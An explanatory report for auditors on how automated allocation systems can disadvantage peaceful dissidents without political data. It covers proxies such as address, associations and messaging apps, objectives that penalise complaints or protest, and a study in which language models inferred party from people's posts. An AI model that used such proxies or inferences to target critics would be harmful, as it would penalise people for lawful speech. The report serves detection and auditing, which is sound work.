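# Detecting proxy discrimination against dissidents in allocation systems that take no political inputs

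## How an allocator can disadvantage dissidents without political data

Proxy discrimination means treating a group unequally by using information that stands in for membership in it. The best-known case is redlining, in which American financial firms refused to serve neighbourhoods where mostly African Americans lived, so they needed only an address to discriminate. Most research concerns race and sex, but people who criticise a government, a landlord or a utility can also face proxy discrimination. A housing office with no record of anyone's politics still holds addresses, telephone numbers, employers and old complaints, and political opponents are rarely distributed evenly across these.

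### Terms

An *allocator* is a wholly or partly automated system that decides who receives a good or service and how much. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews 75 papers that apply algorithms to health care, disaster relief, organ transplants, homelessness and welfare. One describes a cash-payment programme in Togo during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers trained a model to recognise patterns of poverty in mobile-phone data, then prioritised the poorest people for payments. Phone data can also show who talks to whom, though this is not a criticism of the programme.

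A *dissident* is a person who peacefully opposes or publicly criticises those who control the allocator, whether or not that person belongs to a party. Examples include a tenant who organises a petition against the housing office and a teacher who criticises the mayor in a letter to the newspaper, if the mayor's staff run the grant scheme. Because the definition is limited to peaceful opposition, this report does not cover penalties for offences that a dissident commits, such as refusing a grant to someone who forged the application.

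*Need* is the condition that entitles a person to provision under the allocator's published rules, such as a leaking roof or an income below a stated line. With this definition, an auditor doesn't have to decide what people deserve and can hold the allocator to a standard its owners have already accepted in public. The drawback is that the rules themselves may be biased against some people.

A *disparity* is any difference between what dissidents and others receive, whatever the cause. *Targeting* is the part of a disparity that arises because people are dissidents or resemble them, rather than because they need less. For example, if dissidents in a town happen to live in newer houses, fewer of them will qualify for roof repairs, which creates a disparity without targeting.

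The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights forbids discrimination based on political or other opinion. In *General comment No. 20* (2009), CESCR, the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant, says, for example, that no state may make food assistance conditional on allegiance to a party. The comment covers both open exclusion and rules that look neutral but have a disproportionate effect. It also covers people who are only perceived as members of a group, which is why the definition of targeting includes people who only resemble dissidents.

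### Why deleting the political field does not help

An allocation system can disadvantage dissidents even without political data, because a learning algorithm can effectively recreate the missing attribute from the attributes that remain. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, notes that this is why computer scientists generally don't favour "blindness", their term for leaving the attribute out. A *proxy* for dissent is a feature, or combination of features, that is statistically associated with dissent and can stand in for it. Similarly, a postal code can serve as a proxy for ethnicity in a segregated city. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race and turns applicants down for having attended a particular high school. Combinations are harder to spot, since each feature may look harmless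 alone. Union membership, a bus route and a cancelled newspaper subscription might together indicate dissent much more strongly than any one of them does.

A system can hold such data without discriminating. Building on Tschantz's work, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) distinguish *proxy capacity* from *proxy use* in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*. Applied to politics, proxy capacity is the extent to which a feature could be used to tell dissidents from others, and proxy use occurs when a model's decisions depend on a component associated with dissent. An example from Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, shows the difference. A bank knows its applicants' postal codes, two of which cover mostly white areas and two mostly black ones. If the bank lends only in the two mostly white areas, it uses the code as a proxy for race. If it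 lends in one mostly white area and one mostly black area, perhaps because both are suburban, it could still infer race from the code, but its decisions do not use that information.

Capacity is very common. Tschantz warns that it can be measured in so many ways that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and label almost any feature a proxy. He advises concentrating on features with the most capacity or with other signs of discrimination. Fagan finds no clear legal test in the United States for the use of proxies. He proposes a test under which, if two tools predict equally well, the one with less total proxy power is more equitable.

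### Three origins of the harm

An official who wants to hurt a group without naming it in the rules may use a proxy, a criterion that mainly affects the group's members. According to *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020), redlining worked this way, and refusing to serve whole districts was useful to firms because it let them pursue a discriminatory aim covertly.

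In Turkey, officials chose such criteria by hand. After the failed coup of July 2016, emergency decrees removed 125,678 public servants from their posts. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) reproduces the eleven criteria used to compile the lists of names, citing an opinion of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They include payments to a particular bank, use of the messaging application ByLock, the schools that an employee's children attended, membership of trade unions that the government had closed, and information from colleagues or neighbours. For the armed forces, the navy's personnel department ran a scoring spreadsheet known as the FETÖ-Meter. It had 97 main criteria and 290 sub-criteria, according to *Turkey*, Statewatch's press release announcing the study. The state news agency reported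 that at least 810,000 people were profiled.

The case only partly fits the subject. The government was looking for followers of Fethullah Gülen, the cleric it blamed for a coup attempt that left 246 people dead, and it called them terrorists, so on its face this was not a search for peaceful critics. The purpose was also public, since the spreadsheet's designer explained in interviews how it worked. But officials treated banking, schooling and friendships as evidence of allegiance, and other allocators could use the same method. Turkut and Yıldız also argue that the authorities later used such tools against Kurdish and leftist groups and finally against nearly all dissent.

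A deliberately planted proxy may leave no visible gap between groups in a system's decisions. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that favours white areas and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The offers then show no association with race, although the model still uses postal code as a proxy for it.

A model can also harm dissidents by copying past biased decisions, even if nobody now in office wishes them ill. Suppose that grant officers spent ten years judging petitioners' applications more harshly than everyone else's, and that the town then trains a model on their files to predict what an officer would have decided. Barocas and Selbst (2015) warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that data mining can carry over the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. The statistical reason, according to Weerts and colleagues,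 is that any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce an association between the outcome it predicts and a protected trait. High accuracy would not show that the model is fair, because the town would measure accuracy against the old files, and a model would score best on them by refusing the people the officers refused.

The remaining origin is an optimiser whose objective is served by disadvantaging dissidents. Prince and Schwarcz illustrate this mechanism with a life insurer whose software is instructed only to minimise future claims. The software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to testing for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because many members have the variants in their families, though the insurer may not know this. It would probably stop predicting claims in a model that included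 each applicant's genetic risk. Prince and Schwarcz argue that the harm to African American applicants would be fortuitous, since membership would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The same test can be applied to dissent. If a feature would no longer help an allocator that had data on who the dissidents were, politics was what made the feature useful. An obvious candidate is an allocator that its owners reward for a quiet town or penalise for the cost of complaints. Removing the most intuitive proxies does little good in such a case, according to Prince and Schwarcz, because the software then finds less intuitive ones.

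Their argument holds only if the forbidden trait carries information about the goal that acceptable data do not supply more directly. If the goal is to mend leaking roofs and a surveyor has inspected every roof, an applicant's politics adds nothing to the prediction, so reconstructing it would not help an optimiser. Many published allocators aim at something close to need. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 76 percent of the 75 papers they reviewed set goals centred on the people served, and that vulnerability was the most common measure in health care and disaster relief. Others minimised cost or the resources used. Very few paid attention to bias. These are research papers from 2020 to 2023, most of them about health care, so they are weak evidence of what a ministry or a housing office actually runs.

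The three origins can occur together, and each leaves evidence in a different place. Evidence of a planted proxy may appear in correspondence and drafts of the rules. Evidence of copied bias may appear in the training records, and evidence of a proxy found by an optimiser may appear in the goal its designers wrote down.

### Dependence on one provider

How much a lower approval rate harms dissidents depends on what they can do after a refusal. A household that loses a repair grant can pay a builder out of wages, borrow, or move to another town, and a critic of the government who has a private employer can go on criticising. Someone who gets income, housing and care from a single provider has none of these options, so even a slightly lower approval rate for critics is a continuing penalty for speech. Few people are in that position now, but full automation of work could put most people in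 it. If machines did everything that employers now pay people to do, wages would disappear, and people without capital would live on what the owners of the machines, or the state that taxes them, chose to pass on. The provider would also have less reason for restraint, since it would no longer need the labour or taxes of the people it disfavoured. It might still be generous, as some governments that live on oil revenue are, but if it were not, its critics would have no other source of support.

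### The running example

In a hypothetical town, 100,000 households apply for a home repair grant. Of these, 2,000 are dissident, so the *base rate*, the share of applicant households that are dissident, is 2 percent. The application form has no questions about politics.

Of the 10,000 applicants in District N, 1,000 are dissident households. The other 1,000 dissident households are among the 90,000 applicants in the rest of the town. The allocator approves 60 percent of applications from District N and 80 percent of those from elsewhere. Within each area, it approves dissidents and other applicants at the same rate.

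| | District N | Elsewhere | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissident households | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Dissident households approved | 600 | 800 | 1,400 (70.0%) |
| Other households | 9,000 | 89,000 | 98,000 |
| Other households approved | 5,400 | 71,200 | 76,600 (78.2%) |

Dissidents are thus 8.2 percentage points less likely to get the grant, although no dissident fares worse than the household next door. The gap is the product of two numbers. One is the penalty for living in District N, which is 20 points. The other is the difference between the share of dissidents who live there (50 percent) and the share of other households who do (9,000 of 98,000, or 9.2 percent):

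0.20 × (0.500 − 0.092) = 0.082

If dissidents were as likely as everyone else to live in District N, the second number would be zero and so would the gap, however harshly the allocator treated the district.

An address is a poor indicator of whether a household is dissident. Of the 10,000 households that face the lower rate, 9,000 are not dissident. If the allocator had applied the 80 percent rate in District N, it would have approved 2,000 more applications there, 1,800 of them from non-dissident households. An official could truthfully say that nine in ten of those who lost out were not dissidents. But the gap would remain, because a dissident household is more than five times as likely as any other to live in the penalised district.

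Any of the three origins could have produced this table. Someone at the town hall may have written a rule against District N, a model may have learned to reproduce the habits of earlier officers, or an optimiser may have learned that money spent there brings more complaints. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as differences in the condition of the roofs. The figures so far don't include roof condition, so it is still unclear how much of the 8.2-point disparity is targeting.

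An audit of the scheme would proceed in this order:

1. Read the objective, to see what the allocator rewards and what it penalises.
2. List the features that could reveal dissent, alone or combined.
3. Test whether the model's decisions depend on them.
4. Measure what dissidents and others receive.
5. Adjust for need.
6. Decide what the evidence warrants.

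## Objectives that turn an allocator against dissidents

An allocator's *objective* is the quantity its designers set it to maximize or minimize. In a housing office, this might be a formula for ranking applications or an outcome that a model learns to predict from old files. Part of the objective may be outside the software, such as in a contract that pays the operator less for every complaint. An auditor should collect every part of the objective before looking at any decisions. If it includes a penalty for trouble or protest, the allocator can score better by distinguishing dissidents from other people.

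A *compliance-cost objective* penalises the allocator for the expense of checks, appeals, complaints and enforcement. A *stability objective* rewards it for less protest, unrest or open opposition, usually counted over a whole town or district. An *unrest-reduction objective* has the same aim but applies to individuals, using estimates of how a grant would change its recipient's behaviour. These objectives affect dissidents in different ways, and sometimes favour them.

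### Compliance cost

The simplest compliance-cost formula is:

score = need − expected handling cost

Suppose two households want the last repair grant, and the allocator scores each one by subtracting its expected handling cost from its need, both measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One household has a need of 0.5 and a record of appeals that puts its expected cost at 0.4, so it scores 0.1. The other has a need of only 0.3, but its expected cost is 0.1, so it scores 0.2 and gets the grant.

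Nothing in the formula concerns politics. It affects dissidents because people who criticise an office in public are probably more likely to appeal against its decisions and to ask for its reasons in writing. It also harms others, such as people with complicated illnesses or people whose files the office keeps getting wrong. The formula assigns the expense of an appeal to the applicant even when the appeal succeeds because the office made a mistake.

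An allocator can reasonably consider cost, since a town that spends less on each roof can mend more of them. But an auditor should separate the cost of providing the service, such as scaffolding for a tall house, from the cost of answering people who challenge the allocator's decisions, because only minimizing the second rewards the allocator for avoiding critics.

This penalty can grow, because each refusal can prompt another complaint. For example, a household with a need of 0.5 and an expected handling cost of 0.1 scores 0.4. In the first year the cut-off for a grant is 0.45, so the allocator refuses. The household complains, which adds 0.1 to its expected cost. In the second year there is more money, so the cut-off falls to 0.35. The household now scores 0.3 and is refused again, while a neighbour with an equally bad roof who didn't complain still scores 0.4 and gets a grant. If the household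 complains twice more, its score falls to 0.1, although its roof is no better.

Each refusal leads to a complaint, which raises the household's predicted cost and so makes the next refusal more likely. Checking the model's accuracy won't reveal this problem, since the households it marks as expensive do go on to complain, partly because they keep being refused.

Complaints fall when an office mends more roofs, but also when people are afraid to complain or have given up, and when the office favours applicants who would never complain anyway. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that residents are satisfied. An objective of minimising complaints does not favour mending roofs over the other ways of reducing them, and mending roofs may well be the most expensive.

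### The precedent in health care

A well-documented case of a cost figure distorting an allocator concerns race. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

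The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much the patient would cost the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The software prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to underrate how ill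 Black patients were. To explain the gap in cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on the obstacles that poor patients face in getting care, and on discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and doctors.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

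They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those ranked highest by a model that predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when the model predicted chronic conditions instead. Human review did little to correct the original software. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

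The study is only a partial precedent. It covers one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. The hospital's software also selected patients expected to cost more and passed over Black patients because they seemed to cost less, whereas a compliance-cost objective passes over people who seem to cost more. In both cases, though, the cost depends partly on how an institution and a group of people have dealt with each other in the past, so an allocator that relies on it will let that history affect new decisions.

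*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has auditors ask whether the outcome a model predicts is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. An auditor in the town would likewise ask whether the model predicts the condition of a roof or only something correlated with it, such as past spending on the address.

### Stability across a whole town

A stability objective can be written for the town as a whole:

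town score = total need met − w × number of protests

Here w is the weight that the allocator's owners put on having fewer protests. Any decision that lowers the number of protests raises the score, though the formula may look harmless because it has no term for any individual. An allocator can easily learn where and when protests tend to happen.

In District N, where half of the town's dissidents live, such an objective could raise approvals or lower them. If past data suggest that grants calm people, the allocator will favour the district. If the data suggest that protesters move away when their houses fall into disrepair, it will approve fewer grants there, because the objective doesn't count protests in other towns. An auditor can't tell from the formula alone which will happen.

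Human officials have allocated money in a similar way. In *Buying Inertia*, Pan (2015) studied Dibao, the Chinese programme that pays cash to households below a local income line. Cities sometimes give these households one-off benefits on top of the monthly payment. Pan recorded the dates of these benefits from January 2008 to June 2013 and found that cities tended to distribute them just before the annual political meetings, when officials expect protests, and in places where officials feared protest more.

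### Unrest reduction, person by person

An unrest-reduction objective adds a term for each claimant:

score = need + 0.5 × (unrest averted − unrest enabled)

"Unrest averted" is the protest the allocator predicts a grant will prevent, for example because the recipient will be grateful or have something to lose. "Unrest enabled" is the protest it predicts a grant will make possible, for example because an organiser who no longer spends her weekends patching a roof has more time to organise. Suppose three people apply for two grants.

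| Claimant | Need | Unrest averted | Unrest enabled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet claimant | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Protester who can be appeased | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Committed organiser | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the allocator ranked claimants by need alone, it would give grants to the organiser and the quiet claimant. Adding the unrest term moves the organiser's grant to the protester, even though the organiser is the neediest of the three and the protester is the least needy.

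The protester and the organiser are both dissidents. One of them gets a grant with or without the unrest term, but the term changes which one. An auditor who compared approval rates would find that half of the dissidents succeeded in either case and might conclude that the term had no effect.

If full automation left most people dependent on one provider, keeping them quiet would be one of the provider's few remaining reasons to support them. It would gain little from supporting someone who would keep protesting anyway.

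### Dibao as a tool for buying quiet

Pan describes two poor families (names changed) in neighbouring parts of Qingdao. When Mrs Wang, a street vendor whose husband had been injured, asked about Dibao, her residents' committee, which runs government programmes in the neighbourhood, told her not to apply. Mr Li, a healthy man in his forties, had recently left prison and was threatening to petition and protest over an injury he suffered there. Block captains, neighbours who acted as informants, reported his threats. The director of his residents' committee and a police officer visited him repeatedly, and the committee helped him get Dibao so that he would not protest.

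To test whether such threats make a difference more generally, Pan posted 1,044 requests for help on county government web forums. Each came from a fictional unemployed man with a sick mother and a son at school. About half added two sentences saying that people around him were in the same position and that, without help, they would work out what they could do together. Counties replied to 32 percent of the plain requests and 42 percent of those with the veiled threat. The share of counties that gave specific information on how to apply also rose from 13 to 19 percent.

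The experiment measured replies, not grants, so it shows only that officials paid more attention. The added sentences hinted at collective action, but they also told the county that more people were in need, which would be a good reason to reply even for an official who did not fear protest.

Pan's survey of 97 neighbourhoods in four cities gives more direct evidence about who receives benefits. She used former prisoners as a rough indicator of people whom officials consider likely to cause disruption. The estimated probability that Dibao recipients included former prisoners was 43 percent where residents knew their block captains well and 14 percent elsewhere. But the estimated probability that recipients included disabled people was somewhat lower where block captains were well known (80 percent against 97 percent).

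The survey is suggestive, but the sample was small and the estimates are imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1 to 48 percentage points for the difference in former prisoners. In addition, many former prisoners are not dissidents. Most committees that named a crime named drug use, although Pan notes that the authorities also use drug detention centres to hold people they can't prosecute.

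Officials could make these choices without openly breaking the rules. A committee might count a mobile phone or help from relatives against one family, but tell another in the same financial position to move its valuables elsewhere until the review was over. An auditor who checked the paperwork would find that both decisions followed the policy. Leng's *How China’s ‘dibao’ social safety net is being used to silence dissent* describes the eligibility standards as opaque and cites a 2012 Chinese Academy of Social Sciences study that found only 20 to 30 percent of entitled households received the benefit.

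The committees could target people this way only if they knew who was discontented, and by Pan's measure only about a third of the neighbourhoods had block captains who could find out. She suggests technology may make it much easier to gather this information covertly. An automated allocator with access to people's communications might not need block captains.

The money also brought surveillance. *Repressing with Social Assistance*, a chapter in Pan's later work, describes how Dibao increased contact between officials and the people they wanted to control, which made them easier to watch and left them obliged to the state and dependent on it. Pan calls this "repressive assistance". Mr Li got his income, but the officials who arranged it had already visited his home several times to find out what he might do.

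According to a nationally representative survey in the same chapter, repressive assistance may not reduce contentious activity on average among the people it targets. It does deter specific acts when officials watch a person closely.

Paying people to stop petitioning and protesting can also encourage them to do it again. Pan cites a case from a study by Chen in which a county in Jiangxi province gave Dibao payments of 100 yuan a month to veterans who had petitioned together in 2006. They petitioned again the next year, and the county doubled the payments and promised annual increases of 15 percent. In 2010 thousands of veterans protested in the provincial capital. This is a feedback loop like the one for complaints, except that here collective action leads to a grant, which encourages more collective action.

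Other residents noticed when former prisoners received Dibao. Committees in those neighbourhoods had an estimated 55 percent probability of naming residents' complaints as a main difficulty, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Yet residents in both groups of neighbourhoods were about equally satisfied with the programme. This is some evidence that complaints are a poor measure of how well a scheme serves people, although Pan's team interviewed only about three residents in each neighbourhood.

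An auditor therefore has to look for favour and attached conditions as well as refusal. A table of approvals would not distinguish Mr Li's grant, which came with police visits, from one that came without them. The records to ask for include home visits, reporting duties, the length of each award and the reasons for ending it. The Dibao research mainly documents favour and surveillance. The formula implies that an allocator would refuse a committed organiser, but Pan's findings don't test this.

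### Rerunning the allocator without the suspect term

The most direct test of a suspicious term in the objective is to set its weight to zero, rerun the allocation with the same applications and the same number of grants, and compare the two lists of recipients. In the compliance-cost example, the household with the record of appeals would then score 0.5 and rank above the one that scores 0.3. In the unrest example, the organiser would replace the protester. The auditor should compare the lists name by name, because the recipients can change even when the total for each group stays the same.

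In the town, the allocator approves 78,000 of the 100,000 applications. Suppose District N does worse only because of a compliance-cost term. If the auditor reran the allocator with that term set to zero and the number of grants unchanged, approval would be 78 percent everywhere. District N would gain 1,800 grants and the rest of the town would lose 1,800. Among dissident households, 180 more would succeed in District N and 20 fewer elsewhere, a net gain of 160. If District N stayed at 60 percent in the rerun, the term would not be the cause, and the auditor would have to look for another cause, such as the condition of the roofs.

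Resetting a weight works only if the term is separate from the rest of the formula. In the hospital software, cost was the outcome that the model predicted, so there was no term to delete. The auditor then has to train a second model on a different outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, using the same data and settings. Training often involves some randomness, so it also helps to train the original model twice. If those two versions disagree about 500 applicants, a change of 500 after the term is removed is weak evidence that the term mattered.

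*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, another method for finding a distorted outcome in health claims, using a sample of only 1,024 patients. However, it compares patients by race, and a housing office has no equivalent record of applicants' politics. A rerun can show which applications change places without such a record, but it is harder to work out whether the applicants who lose out are dissidents.

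A rerun can also miss harm. If the need score comes from old decisions that were biased against petitioners, the bias will remain after the cost term is removed. People who stopped applying after several refusals won't appear in either list. The auditor can't set a term to zero in the software if it exists only in a manager's bonus scheme, or if committees make the decisions, as in programmes like Dibao. If a rerun changes nothing, the auditor can therefore rule out only the removed term as a source of harm.

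### The case for stability goals

The owners of an allocator might defend a stability goal by arguing that disorder harms everyone. Riots destroy homes and close shops, and poor people may suffer most because they can least afford to replace what they lose. If a small grant to an angry man prevents a riot, his neighbours benefit too, including those who agree with him. A threat of protest can also help identify people who have been badly treated, since they have more reason to protest.

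The strength of this defence depends on what the allocator counts as disorder. It is strongest for violence, but dissidents by definition oppose those in power peacefully. The officials in Pan's study worried about much more than violence. Before the World Expo in Shanghai, the city's justice bureau issued an order listing what to prevent former prisoners from doing, which included joining petitions as well as committing new crimes. Pan argues that most of the disruption officials wanted to prevent was extremely unlikely to threaten the government's survival. An auditor should therefore ask for the list of events that any measure of unrest counts. If the list includes petitions, complaints or lawful marches, the allocator's goal penalises dissent itself.

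The defence also assumes that using benefits to prevent unrest works. The Dibao evidence gives little support for this, and CDDRL's *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020), a summary of Pan's book from a Stanford University research centre, adds that the policy can set off unrest among people who are denied benefits and that it damages the government's reputation for competence. The summary uses Pan's term "seepage" for how the aim of quelling dissent changed the goals of unrelated parts of government. A stability goal could spread from policing to a repair grant in the same way.

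Giving money to the people who need it most may keep the peace at least as well. In Mrs Wang's neighbourhood the committee didn't know who might cause trouble, so it gave Dibao to elderly and severely disabled people, partly to avoid quarrels over fairness. Pan found no more complaints in neighbourhoods where disabled people received Dibao than in those where they didn't. But this approach also has a drawback, since Mrs Wang was poor too and got nothing.

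A narrower stability goal is easier to defend. A town could count only injuries and property damage, and use the figures to decide where to put street lights or youth clubs rather than which household gets a new roof. If the system's owners still want a stability term in the formula for individual grants, they can rerun the allocation with and without it to see which households would get less because of it.

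## Which features reveal dissent

An allocator can single out dissidents only if its data distinguish them from other people. The second step of an audit is to list the features that could do this. The list measures proxy capacity, and auditors need a separate test to find out whether the model uses a feature. The most likely candidates are where people live, whom they associate with, how they communicate and what they have complained about. Most of the research is only an indirect guide because it concerns supporters of the two large American parties, who are much easier to count than dissidents.

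### Location

Neighbours often share political views. Some people choose to live among the like-minded, others choose by income, age or race, which correlate with politics, and where people live also influences how they vote. Brown and Enos compared every registered American voter with the 1,000 voters living nearest, and they give the detailed results in *Supplemental Information for The Measurement of Partisan Sorting for 180 Million Voters*. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Democrats and Republicans do live in different worlds* (2021), they found that supporters of the two parties live apart even within the same neighbourhood, and that this separation is distinct from racial segregation. An auditor who has checked whether a district code is a proxy for race therefore still has to check whether it is a proxy for politics.

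An address reveals much more about some people's politics than others'. In Brown and Enos's estimates, Republicans made up about 43 percent of voters nationally. The median Democrat lived in a census tract, an area of a few thousand people, where Republicans made up 35 percent of voters, so knowing the tract lowers the estimated chance that a voter is Republican by only 8 points. But for the most isolated tenth of Democrats, the Republican share was 7 percent or less, which makes an address there a very good clue to a voter's party.

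Smaller areas tend to reveal more about their residents' politics. The median Democrat's exposure to Republicans was 37 percent when measured by postal code and 35 percent by tract. The Harvard Crimson reports about 30 percent on the study's main measure, which gives more weight to closer neighbours. If an allocator needs a location only to know how much wind a roof must withstand, it could store the wind zone and discard the address.

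A place's politics can also change while its code stays the same. *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.* (Brown, Cantoni and colleagues, 2025) followed 143 million voters and found that geographic separation by party rose steadily from 2008 to 2020. People moving house accounted for only 12 percent of the change in counties becoming more Democratic and 14 percent in those becoming more Republican. New voters and people switching party accounted for much more. An auditor who measured a district's politics five years ago should measure them again.

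Party is a poor substitute for dissent, however. Each big party has the support of nearly half the voters, whereas dissidents might be 2 percent of a population. Someone who campaigns against the housing office may vote for either party or neither, and in 2018, 30.6 percent of registered voters in the states that Brown and colleagues studied were aligned with neither. Most opposition voters never criticise anyone in public. Dissidents may instead cluster where people share a grievance, such as on an estate where the heating keeps failing. An address there would indicate both dissent and need.

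Location also has innocent uses, since a surveyor has to find the house. But even a rough location can serve as a political proxy if the allocator's owners want one. In 2025, the US government cancelled energy grants, mostly in states that had voted against the president, which raised the suspicion that it had used location this way.

### Associations

Friends tend to resemble each other, a pattern that sociologists call homophily, and groups often recruit through friends. A household that has never expressed a political opinion may therefore reveal something about its politics through its referees, its emergency contact or the clubs it belongs to. An allocator can need this data for ordinary reasons, such as to confirm an applicant's income with an employer.

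The names of organisations can be especially revealing, because founders choose them to attract people who share their views. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used names as a sign of political views when deciding which organisations should be exempt from tax. It had a legitimate reason to look for campaign activity, because charities may not take part in election campaigns and social welfare organisations may do so only to a limited extent.

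George (2013), the inspector general who oversees the IRS, told Congress in *TIGTA Says IRS Targeting Allegations Were Substantiated* that by June 2011 IRS staff were instead picking out applications that mentioned "Tea Party", "Patriots" or "9/12 Project", names associated with conservative groups. They also picked out applications concerned with government spending, debt or taxes, and those that criticized how the country was being run. This last criterion was hardly a proxy, because such criticism is close to dissent itself.

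The criteria were not very good at finding campaign activity. George's office reviewed 296 of the applications that staff had set aside and found no sign of significant campaigning in 91 of them, though the IRS disagreed. From samples of other applications, the office estimated that staff had missed more than 175 organisations with such signs.

The harm came mainly through delay and intrusive questions, including requests for information about donors. By December 2012 the agency had approved 108 of the 296 applications, 28 applicants had withdrawn, and 160 were still waiting, some after more than three years. The agency had refused no applications, so an auditor who compared only refusal rates would have missed the harm.

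TIGTA's later *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017) examined 17 other criteria, including "Progressive", "Occupy" and "ACORN Successors", a label for offshoots of a disbanded community-organising network. The auditors found 146 applications with signs of political activity that staff had processed while these criteria were in use, and could confirm that the criteria had played a part in 83 of them. Eight of the 14 applications under "ACORN Successors" took more than a year, compared with 8 of the 61 under "Progressive".

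The IRS therefore singled out groups on both sides, but apparently not to the same extent. In July 2012 it reviewed 199 social welfare organisations from the batch that led to the 2013 report and, by name alone, classed about three-quarters as conservative and fewer than 10 as liberal. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) confirms that the later report covered far fewer organisations, but warns that the two sets of criteria are difficult to compare.

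IRS officials told Inspector General George's office that nobody outside the agency had influenced the criteria, and he blamed poor oversight. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, cites the inspector general's findings that employees either did not understand the law or thought it unworkable. A proxy for politics can enter a system just because staff want to sort applications quickly.

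### Communication

People can reveal their politics even when they write about something else. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, using two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party. The second was 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers classed as Republican or Democratic because their comments had been well received in a forum for that party. The researchers excluded everything these Reddit users had written in the two party forums.

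The researchers gave the texts to two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and asked each to name the writer's party and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a group's members that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that group that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

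A single text was a weak clue. GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit. The scores improved when the researchers combined each person's texts and counted only the model's most confident guesses.

| GPT-4o, all of a user's texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts in the politics category | 0.750 | 0.829 |
| Texts in all other categories | 0.685 | 0.799 |

The other categories included religion and economics, which often overlap with politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 from texts about religion alone, and it did worse on sport, music and fashion. But the results remained strong when the researchers used a stricter filter to remove political content. Deleting suspicious words would probably not solve the problem either. Both parties' supporters used the word "abortion" about equally often, for example, so the models seem to have relied on how people used it.

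Neither model needed a training set of people whose politics were already known, so an ordinary town hall could make this kind of inference. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. However, the study covers only English-speaking Americans, two parties and people who were unusually willing to show their allegiance. Lee and colleagues did not test whether a model can recognise a critic of the local housing office.

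Dissidents would also be harder to identify because they are rare, whereas the study had roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Suppose a model read the letters of all 100,000 applicants in the hypothetical town and correctly classified 80 percent of dissident households and 80 percent of the others. It would flag 1,600 dissident households and 19,600 others, so only 7.5 percent of the flagged households would be dissident. Like an address in District N, the flag would be weak evidence that any one household was dissident. But if the allocator moved every flagged household to the back of the queue, it would delay 80 percent of dissidents and only 20 percent of everyone else.

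An allocator may need to read letters to find out, for example, what is wrong with a roof. The risk of discrimination increases if it also remembers other conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, stored statements about guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination in ChatGPT's memory or settings. Its answers to later questions on other subjects leaned towards the politics those statements implied. This suggests that an applicant's remark about the mayor could affect how a similar system handles a later request about a roof. The stored statements were openly political, so the study does not show that a system can infer politics from neutral text.

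Using a particular messaging app can be enough to mark someone as a dissident, whatever the messages contain. Turkish courts treated use of ByLock, an app on the government's list of criteria after the 2016 coup attempt, as proof of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), which concerned a teacher convicted mainly on his alleged use of ByLock, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that using the app could suggest some connection with the Gülen movement. But it found that the Turkish courts had in effect presumed guilt from use of the app, without establishing that the teacher had the knowledge and intent the offence required. It also found that he had not had a fair chance to challenge the data, and that Turkey had violated his freedom of association by counting his membership of a lawful trade union against him. About 8,500 similar cases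 were pending before the court.

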